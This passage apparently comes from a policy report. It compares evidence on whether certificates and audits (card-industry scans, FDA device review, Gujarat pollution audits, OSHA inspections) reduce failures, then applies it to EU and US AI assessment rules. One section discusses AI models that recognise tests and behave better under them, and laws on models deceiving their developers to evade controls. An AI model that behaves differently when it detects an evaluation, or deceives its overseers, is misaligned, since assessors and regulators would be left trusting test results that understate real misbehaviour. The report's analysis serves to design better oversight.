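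Across the five distinct scanners, 85 flaws remained when the flawed shop passed. The scanners had missed 64 of them. They had found the other 21, about a quarter, but did not require the researchers to fix them. Those 21 are the clearest sign of leniency, though the guidelines did not require fixing all of them.

Many of these misses were probably technical failures. The researchers ran four general web scanners, which issue no certificates, on the application flaws that the card-industry scanners had missed. Together they found only two, the unencrypted login and one of the two SQL injection flaws. The scanning companies had also tried to find flaws, sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests per scan. Being paid by the companies they scan could still matter indirectly, because a scanning company whose customers want to pass has little reason to invest in finding more flaws.

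The Delve allegations are about auditor independence, not weak tests. If they are true, some auditors did no real testing, and a better standard would not have helped. When a vendor recommends the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the vendor as well as the client, because rejecting many of the vendor's customers could end the referrals.

None of these cases changed who paid while keeping the check the same, so we cannot tell from them how much payment matters by itself. A field experiment on auditors' pay, described in the next section, comes closer. Testing the assessors more often would help however much payment matters. The Council could test approved scanners on disguised shops whose flaws change over time, much as Rahaman and colleagues did. Scanners that missed or ignored flaws would risk losing their approval, even if shops went on paying for the scans.

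## Why some certificates predict fewer failures and others do not

Some of the certificates examined so far were associated with fewer failures, some with more, and several with no measurable difference. The table compares the cases.

| Certificate | Assessor | Comparison | Link with fewer failures | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval of medical devices | FDA | Recalls of approved and of cleared devices | Reversed: 2.7 times the hazard of recall in Dubin and colleagues | Approved devices are more dangerous to begin with |
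| Clearance of AI-enabled devices | FDA | Recalls with and without a reported clinical study | Weak: 2.8 times the odds without one in Lee and colleagues, little left after adjustment in Ren and colleagues | Built-in hardware may explain the gap |
| Federal certificate for health records | Approved testing organisations | Warnings in working hospitals, no uncertified group | Unknown: a third of dangerous orders got no warning in 2018 | Hospitals change the settings |
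| Airliner software, Levels A and B | Mostly the maker's engineers, under the FAA | Faults remaining at the two levels | None found | Level A software may be harder to get right |
| Type approval of diesel cars | National authorities | Emissions of cars approved with and without a road test | Strong | The Volkswagen scandal came at the same time |
| Common Criteria | Laboratory that the vendor pays, then a national body | Known vulnerabilities at higher and lower levels | None in number, weak in severity | Popular products get more scrutiny |
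| Cyber Essentials | Certification body, mostly from a questionnaire | Insurance claims with and without a certificate | Apparently very strong: 92% fewer claims | Careful firms may be the ones that apply |
| TRUSTe privacy seal | TRUSTe, for a fee from the site | Websites with and without the seal | Reversed: 2.2 times as likely to be untrustworthy | The ratings did not measure what the seal covered |
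| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Better Business Bureau, for a fee from the site | Websites with and without the seal | Moderate: 1.0% untrustworthy against 2.5% | Only three bad members, so perhaps chance |
| Card-industry scan | Scanning company that the shop pays | Flaws left in one test shop after it passed | Unknown for breaches; 7 to 25 of 29 flaws remained | Nobody compared breaches |

ISO 26262, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 have no row because nobody appears to have published a comparison of failures for them. The rows for Cyber Essentials and the privacy seals compare certified organisations with uncertified ones, while those for medical devices, airliner software and Common Criteria products compare a stricter check with a lighter one. A link between a stricter check and more failures does not mean that the check does harm, since the FDA sends the most dangerous devices to premarket approval.

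Six features might explain the differences: whether the check measures behaviour in use, whether its content is known in advance, who chooses and pays the assessor, whether the certificate still holds after an update, whether people investigate failures and act on them, and how fast the technology changes. Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of six yes-or-no features, which can combine in 64 ways, especially because airliners have most of the favourable features at once.

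Better-designed studies exist outside software. They concern factory pollution and workplace injuries, so their results may not apply to software, but some use random selection, which none of the software cases had.

### Auditors whom the client does not pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the factories most likely to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution and reports the readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed them to lose their licence for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, as makers do under most of the private schemes in the table.

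Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year field experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, mostly textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
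- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants outside the reform. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Some auditors had probably not taken all their samples. Plants paid them about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around $800.

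Across all pollutants, auditors outside the reform reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was 56 percent. So at most about 66 percent of their passes could have been right, even if they never failed a reading that deserved to pass. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the same calculation gives a maximum of about 92 percent for the reformed plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer passes for the reformed plants than for the others, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the reform.

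Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (95 percent confidence interval, roughly 0.02 to 0.41). This result is less solid than the one about honest reporting because a few very dirty plants outside the reform influence it, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit.

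The experiment supports the view that it matters who chooses and pays the assessor, but it tested all four changes together. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had some effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise it. They doubt that higher fees alone would have changed much, because without re-checks an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent readings.

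Measuring pollution is also routine, and the Gujarat auditors could have done it accurately with standard equipment. Software assessors often cannot find security flaws with standard tools, as the flaws that card-industry scanners missed and the EUCLEAK weakness in security chips suggest. Changing how these assessors are paid would not by itself give them a better method, although regular re-checks would show how often they fail.

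Payment does not explain other cases well. BBBOnLine charged fees similar to TRUSTe's and apparently had better members, and aviation relied on manufacturers' engineers throughout its best decades. The evidence on medical devices is also unclear. The FDA lets accredited outside organisations review some devices in its place. In Ren and colleagues' data, AI-enabled devices eligible for outside review were recalled slightly more often than ineligible ones (5.5 percent against 4.1 percent). After adjustment the direction reversed, and ineligible devices had 1.67 times the hazard of recall, with an interval from 0.86 to 5.05. Eligibility also does not show whether an outside organisation did the review.

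### Workplaces chosen for inspection at random

Government inspections can show whether outside checks prevent harm, though they don't lead to a certificate. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. It paired each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when there were several candidates.

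Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs than the controls. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress why earlier studies had trouble answering the question. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, just as devices with premarket approval have more recalls. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit instead makes inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not anyone inspects.

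Levine and his co-authors also avoided detection bias. Inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and order the employer to keep better ones, so a company's recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if its actual injuries fall. The study used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection does not change the reasons for filing them. Software researchers rarely have such an independent record, since most recalls and many vulnerability reports come from the maker.

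The US federal regulator, OSHA, ran a similar lottery for workplaces with very high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, gives a more cautious estimate in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years (p = 0.07).

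Much of the gap between 3 and 9 percent probably arose because inspections did not always follow the lottery. Inspectors reached about 80 percent of the workplaces selected, and within three years they had visited 24 percent of the others. Selection therefore raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points, and dividing 3 percent by 0.56 gives an effect of about 5 percent per inspection. The longer follow-up and other choices in the analysis may account for the rest. The effect is probably real but could be smaller than the Californian figure.

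Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Regulators therefore have good reason to send their strictest checks to the most dangerous places, but the better they target those places, the worse the checked group will look in a simple comparison with the rest.

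Inspecting one site may also make a company's other sites safer. According to *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, one additional inspection at a company with several sites reduced serious injuries at its other sites by 2.2 percent over the next four years. This lends a little support to assessing companies as well as single products, as the FDA hoped to do with its precertification pilot, although the inspectors in this study had legal powers.

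These visits combined several of the six features. Inspectors looked at the workplace itself, the employer neither chose nor paid them, and violations had consequences. The studies do not show which of these features mattered most, but together with the Gujarat experiment they are good evidence that outside checks can be more than paperwork.

### A certificate for procedures alone

Gujarat's auditors and OSHA's inspectors examined actual conditions, whereas the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 covers only procedures. It is therefore a test of whether a certificate for written procedures achieves little, as one might expect.

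Viswanathan and colleagues used certification records from 1995 to 2016, which BSI says covered roughly 300 certified sites. They matched certified sites with uncertified ones that they estimated had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Certification was associated with 20 percent fewer injury and illness cases, and 24 percent fewer cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

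Safer workplaces were also more likely to apply. Bureau Veritas, which sells this kind of certificate, reports that each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21 percent lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years. For cases that kept someone off work, the figure was 36 percent.

The 20 percent estimate is weaker evidence than the inspection results because the certificates were not assigned at random. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data. If a new manager who cares about safety both applies for a certificate and repairs the machines, the certificate's estimated effect will include the effect of the repairs.

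*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found a much weaker link in a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of which had the certificate.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had a higher death rate, and this was the only statistically significant difference, but it is based on few deaths. The published totals show that the researchers averaged the firms' individual rates, so one death in a ten-person firm would add 0.05 to the certified firms' average, as much as the entire rate for uncertified firms. The certificate was also more common in dangerous industries, and these figures are not adjusted for that.

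The Spanish and American results need not conflict. Within one line of work, careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, while across the whole economy dangerous industries seek it more. Whether certified firms look better or worse than others then depends on the comparison group. This could also affect the software results, because Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with half a million sites of every kind, while the insurers behind the Cyber Essentials figure probably compared small firms with other small firms.

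Some schemes also predict fewer failures because they admit only applicants with a good record. Levine gave Congress the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which require an injury rate below the industry average to join and stay. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the program's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have below-average injury rates by luck, and only those may join. The members will then have few injuries and appear to have improved. BBBOnLine likewise required a satisfactory history of handling complaints, so its seal may have reflected what the bureau already knew about a site. That information is useful to customers, but it isn't evidence that the seal's rules improved conduct.

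If the OHSAS 18001 estimate is roughly right, a check of procedures can reduce harm even when the client pays for it. Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021) describes repeated checks under the scheme, with yearly surveillance audits and a full recertification every three years. Injuries are also easier to learn from than many software failures, because an employer sees them and can change a procedure the next day, while the maker of a security chip usually does not find out when somebody copies a secret key.

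### Measuring behaviour, and knowing the test beforehand

No experiment has isolated the effect of checking how a product behaves in use, so the evidence comes from comparing cases. The best evidence is from diesel cars, whose emissions on the road fell sharply once new models had to pass a road test, although the laboratory limit stayed the same. Hospitals that did better in tests of their own installed systems also had fewer preventable drug injuries, though this may be because careful hospitals do well at both.

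Several cases go against the pattern. The card-industry scanners tested a working shop and still passed it with serious flaws. Assessors for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate only read a questionnaire, yet that scheme has the largest reported difference in failures. DO-178C mostly covers how developers work, but airliners have an excellent safety record. In Gujarat, the rules required auditors to measure real emissions, but this did not help when auditors made up the readings.

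How often a failure occurs explains some of the difference. A short test can catch excess emissions, which occur on almost every drive, but not a fault that appears once in a billion flight hours. For such rare faults, regulators have to rely on indirect evidence about the design and development process. Rarity doesn't explain many of the flaws that card-industry scans missed, because those flaws were present at every scan.

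Knowing a test beforehand undermines a certificate when a firm can pass without doing what the test is meant to show. Volkswagen did this with its defeat device, and eClinicalWorks allegedly did it by typing the 16 drug codes it would be tested on into its software, which did not make the software better at looking up other drugs. The objectives of DO-178C and the five controls of Cyber Essentials are also public, with no obvious harm. A firm that installs security updates because it knows the assessor will ask about them is still safer.

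Plants in Gujarat, both inside and outside the reform, also knew when the auditor would come and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. The colleges' visits were unannounced, so this preparation would create a gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. At the reformed plants, auditors reported about 5 percentage points more compliance than the colleges found. Advance warning may explain part of that gap, but dishonest reporting was clearly the larger problem outside the reform, where the gap was 29 points.

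### Updates, investigations and the pace of change

Some certificates may predict failures poorly because products change after assessment, but the evidence for this is only comparative. Later maintenance introduced most of the defects behind the software recalls that the FDA examined in the 1990s, and Boeing did not repeat its safety analysis after making MCAS more powerful. Database products whose vendors kept their Common Criteria certificates up to date had known vulnerabilities less often than other database products.

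EUCLEAK is the main counterexample, because Infineon's flawed library passed about 80 evaluations. Keeping a certificate current helps only if the original evaluation could have found the flaw.

Aviation is the usual example of learning from failure, since investigators study every accident and regulators use what they find. But the process can be too slow. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash and was grounded only after a second. Chip certifiers learned less from their mistakes, as the discovery of the ROCA vulnerability in 2017 did not lead laboratories to find the EUCLEAK vulnerability.

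Medical device recall data give no sign that strict initial review makes up for weak follow-up. In Dubin and colleagues' data, 31.0 percent of recalled devices with premarket approval had more than one recall, compared with 31.9 percent of those with 510(k) clearance. Some of the later recalls may have concerned unrelated faults. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events for AI-enabled devices were still open when they searched, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may only be awaiting paperwork, but nobody has formally confirmed that the correction is complete.

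The outside studies support one part of this explanation, that bad results need consequences. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the plants that faced severe penalties. A regulator that learns of faults but rarely acts on them should therefore expect less improvement. TRUSTe is a software example, since it relied on outsiders to find violations and, according to the FTC, skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

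The pace of technical change is the hardest explanation to test, because it affects all the others. Airliners change slowly enough for the rules to keep up. But the Cyber Essentials controls have stayed the same since 2014, while the computers they protect have changed much more. Certified firms still reportedly make far fewer insurance claims. Rules about general habits, such as installing updates promptly, may stay useful longer than rules tied to a particular design.

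The new EU scheme for Common Criteria certificates would allow an experiment close to the one in Gujarat. National authorities already have to check a sample of certificates every year, chosen by risk. If they chose part of the sample at random and paid a second laboratory to repeat the search for vulnerabilities, they would learn how often the first laboratory had missed one. They could also tell some laboratories, chosen at random, to expect more re-checks than others, and see whether those laboratories found more flaws before certification.

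## What the record implies for AI conformity assessment

Laboratories in Europe already certify security products, so an experiment with repeated checks could start there soon. Most assessment of AI systems has not begun. The EU's main rules apply from December 2027, and the first compulsory audits in the United States start in 2028. Legislators wrote these rules with little evidence about which kinds of assessment prevent failures, but they can still change the details and collect data before the rules take effect.

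All the rules in the table are laws except ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard.

| Rule | Assessor | What the assessor checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses except biometrics | The provider itself | Its own quality system and documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | The provider or a notified body | Quality system and documentation | 2 December 2027 |
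| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product | AI requirements along with the product's own | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | No conformity assessment, but the Commission supervises | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | None | Developer publishes a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Developer publishes a safety framework | 1 January 2027 |
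| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditor whom the developer hires | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body that the organisation hires | Management system for AI | Voluntary, since 2023 |

### How the EU assesses AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used in one of eight areas, which include biometrics, education, hiring and policing. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need outside assessment under another EU law, as many medical devices do. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The systems must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy,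 robustness and security, which the Act leaves technical standards to define.

In seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses its own system. The Act calls this self-declaration "internal control" and gives notified bodies no part in it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. The provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires that body to examine the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation, and later to check that the provider still follows the approved procedures. If the provider's tests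 do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. The provider can choose any notified body unless the system is meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, in which case a public authority assesses it.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, with the AI requirements added. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains AI. If the law covering the product allows self-declaration, the manufacturer can use it, provided it has applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendment also moved machinery out of this route, and the Commission must write separate AI requirements for it by August 2028.

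Authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards that cover them. They can still find a violation, but they need evidence. The presumption therefore eases the provider's burden of proof. The National Research Council committee, by contrast, wanted developers to argue for each claim explicitly and support it with evidence.

So far this matters little, because most of the standards are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first finished standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal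 effect on 14 October 2026. The others, including those for accuracy, robustness and training data, are still in development.

If the standards are not ready by December 2027, and the European Commission has not issued specifications of its own, all providers of biometric systems will need a notified body. Once the standards arrive, those providers can assess themselves. The standards will therefore reduce outside checking, which makes their quality more important. The European Ombudsman has asked how transparent and inclusive the drafting process is, and the Commission replied that it reviews each standard before listing it.

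The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities were late. The rules had been due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that sold one unit before the rules applied can keep selling identical ones.

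Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendment left these duties in place, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. A developer can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance, but the code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested standards that would provide one.

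### The US state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois define these as risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include expert help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control.

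Developers must also report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm commentary *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows 72 hours, as does Illinois.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires one every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to be covered. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with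 the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor can find that a company followed its framework perfectly without judging whether the framework is any good, so the audit does not certify that a model is safe.

Congress may impose a similar duty. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

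### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing the development or use of AI within an organisation. The organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and reviews and improves its procedures. It decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and selects controls from a list, explaining any it leaves out. A certification body audits the procedures, typically with yearly visits and a full recertification every three years, but does not test how often the organisation's AI gives wrong or harmful answers. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for that purpose.

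ISO/IEC 42001 closely resembles ISO 27001, the information security standard, and rests on the same premise as the FDA's precertification pilot, that organisations with good processes make safe products. The most encouraging evidence for that premise comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard associated with about 20 percent fewer injuries. But researchers could measure this because a US government agency already collected injury data from both certified and uncertified workplaces. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need a list of certificate holders, a count of AI incidents that does not depend on what the holders choose to disclose, and a measure of how much people use each system.

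Even then, the comparison could make certification look less effective than it is, because journalists and researchers may pay more attention to certified companies, or more effective, because careful companies may be the ones that apply.

### Where the rules repeat weak designs

AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, though neither may hold a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. An auditor may still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Illinois requires none of these changes, but it does make the developer publish the audit report, which should discourage the vaguest approvals.

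The EU avoids part of this problem for some systems. The 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and can dismiss it for poor work, although the provider pays it directly. Few systems will qualify, because most listed uses need no outside assessment and AI in regulated products mostly stays with national authorities. Other biometric providers can still look for the most lenient notified body.

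The new rules also mostly require checks of documents and procedures, not of behaviour in use. A notified body can test a system, but most listed uses will not involve one. Illinois's auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework. They can find out whether staff ran the tests it promised before release, but the law does not ask them to repeat those tests. The AI Act does require providers to monitor their systems after sale, which most of the older schemes did not. However, providers collect those data themselves, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

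The Illinois audit lets each developer write much of the standard it has to meet. TRUSTe checked websites against their own privacy policies, and Common Criteria laboratories check products against the vendor's security target, so in both cases a company could pass by promising little. A frontier developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague. Publication discourages vagueness because customers, journalists and employees can compare frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish a justification within 30 days, but a developer whose framework was vague from the start has no need to make such a change.

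Penalties of this size may also be too small to influence the developers. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 percent of yearly revenue, and for the largest it is negligible. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that faced severe penalties. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers and can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system, remove the system from the market and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

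The state laws will reveal little about near misses. In New York and Illinois, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The aviation industry learned a great deal from incidents in which nobody was hurt. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), lists almost the same incidents but drops the injury condition for theft and loss of control, so regulators would hear of many more. The states also exempt individual incident reports from public records laws. New York will publish anonymous totals from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but outside researchers will not be able to use them to connect an incident with an audit.

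Confidentiality keeps details from attackers who could use them, and companies may report incidents more openly if competitors cannot read the reports. But the public needs somebody who can see both the incidents and the audits. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general can see both, and they could publish a comparison without naming companies.

The standards have kept up poorly with technical change. More than three years passed between the Commission's request and the first harmonised standard, and in that time AI agents went from a novelty to doing a large share of software work. EN 18286 may stay useful, as the Cyber Essentials controls have since 2014, because it covers practices such as documenting decisions and handling complaints. A standard for testing accuracy or robustness will become outdated faster, but it would also reveal more about an individual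 system.

### Models that change after the assessment

AI systems change in more ways than most certified software. A provider can retrain its model, a system can keep learning from its users, and the company that supplies the underlying model can replace it. For example, a hiring program may behave differently because a supplier updated its language model, even though neither the program's maker nor the company using it changed anything.

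Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the original documentation. The FDA's advance plans for AI medical devices work in much the same way. The amendment also requires providers and their suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs for compliance. This should help the maker of the hiring program learn of a new model in time. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, as Boeing was when it decided that a more powerful MCAS needed no new safety analysis.

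The exemption for older systems also discourages safety improvements, because a provider that redesigns an exempt system to make it safer may lose the exemption and have to meet every high-risk requirement at once. Vendors of Common Criteria products face a milder version of this problem when a security repair takes a product outside its certificate. Authorities could reduce the disincentive for AI providers by stating that a repair that only removes a known danger is not a significant change of design.

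Illinois requires a public report before the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, so these reports will keep up with new versions better than the annual audits will. By the time an audit appears, the developer may have replaced the models the auditor examined. The audit can still show how reliably the company follows its own rules, which may help predict its behaviour with the next model.

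### Models that recognise tests

During tests, some AI models produce text saying that they are probably being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A rule that makes developers declare software that recognises tests, as US carmakers had to, would therefore not catch it.

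A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave better, but if it does, the test understates how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of ordinary situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test situations, an assessor will measure a rate of 0.5 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent, the measured rate will be 0.1 percent. The assessor would report an 80 percent drop in misbehaviour even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

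Keeping the test questions secret would have defeated the alleged shortcut at eClinicalWorks, but it is not enough for AI, because a model may recognise an unfamiliar question as artificial. Assessors need to measure behaviour in ordinary use, as researchers did when they drove diesel cars on public roads. They could examine a random sample of real sessions, with personal details removed, and compare the rate of misbehaviour there with the rate in the tests. A large gap, whatever its cause, would show that the test results are a poor guide to ordinary use.

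The state laws' treatment of deception makes this comparison harder. A model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls is a reportable incident only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers would test less if every bad result became an official incident. But it leaves regulators without reports of the deception developers find when they test for it, and deception in ordinary use is hard to find.

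### Best performance and consistent performance

An AI model can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and rewording the question can also change its answer. A hypothetical model that always gets 90 percent of the test questions right, and gets each of the others right half the time, will score about 95 percent on a single try. If the assessor asks each question five times and counts it only when every answer is right, the score falls to about 90 percent. If one right answer in five is enough, it rises to nearly 100 percent.

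The two scores from repeated tries have different uses. Someone assessing whether a model could help to build a weapon needs its best performance, because a determined user will keep trying. A hospital or an employer needs to know how many tasks the system gets right every time. The single-try score understates the model's best performance and overstates how many tasks it gets right every time.

Repeating each question and varying its wording would make assessments more informative, but no test of practical size can rule out rare failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that could still mean about 3,000 failures daily. Heavy use also makes AI systems easier to study than aircraft once they are on the market. If a system has a million uses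 a day and somebody checks every one, three days without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence. Checking is difficult because wrong answers often look right.

### Is a weak certificate better than none?

Only some supporters of assessment claim that it predicts safety. New York's legislature justified the RAISE Act by the need for information. It argued in its findings that mandatory, standardised disclosures are necessary to give the government and the public timely and accurate facts, because not all developers provide enough voluntarily. The EU's legislators claim more broadly that the high-risk requirements protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC credits the consumer organisation ANEC with helping to write EN 18286 and promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe,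 unfair or misleading AI".

Several earlier cases support the modest version of this argument. US healthcare providers persuaded the government to keep the privacy and security criteria for health records because small clinics could not check for the features themselves. The eClinicalWorks case shows that a certificate can create liability, since the government's $155 million claim depended on the company's allegedly false statements to its certifier. Illinois likewise forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also makes developers keep the full audit report for five years after they withdraw a model, so if the model causes a disaster, investigators will be able to see what the company knew and promised.

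The National Research Council committee, Edelman, and Graydon and Holloway all warned that people may think a certificate establishes more than it does, though their warnings were not about AI.

The harm from false confidence depends on whether buyers stop doing their own checks. In a hypothetical example, certification removes 30 percent of an AI system's dangerous faults before sale, and hospitals that test the system before using it find half of the faults present. Without certification, 50 percent of the original faults remain if every hospital tests. With certification, 35 percent remain if every hospital still tests, but an average of 52.5 percent remain if half of them stop testing because the system is certified. In this example, certification helps only if fewer than about 43 percent of hospitals stop testing.

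The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Records, liability and access for regulators come from legal duties, which California and New York impose without any audit or seal. False confidence comes from the pass mark. Only a minimum standard requires someone to decide whether a system passes, so the case for a certificate is strongest where that standard consists of simple facts an assessor can check reliably, such as whether a system keeps a log or lets a person override it. For claims such as "robust" or "safe", a report stating what the assessor tested, what went wrong and how uncertain the result is would inform buyers without overstating the evidence, though many buyers will not read it.

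### What a regulator could learn in three years

Hiring software is a good test case for the AI Act because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, providers assess their own systems, and outsiders can measure discrimination, one important kind of failure. To find out by the end of 2030 whether assessed hiring systems discriminate less, a regulator would need the following data.

| Data | Purpose |
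|---|---|
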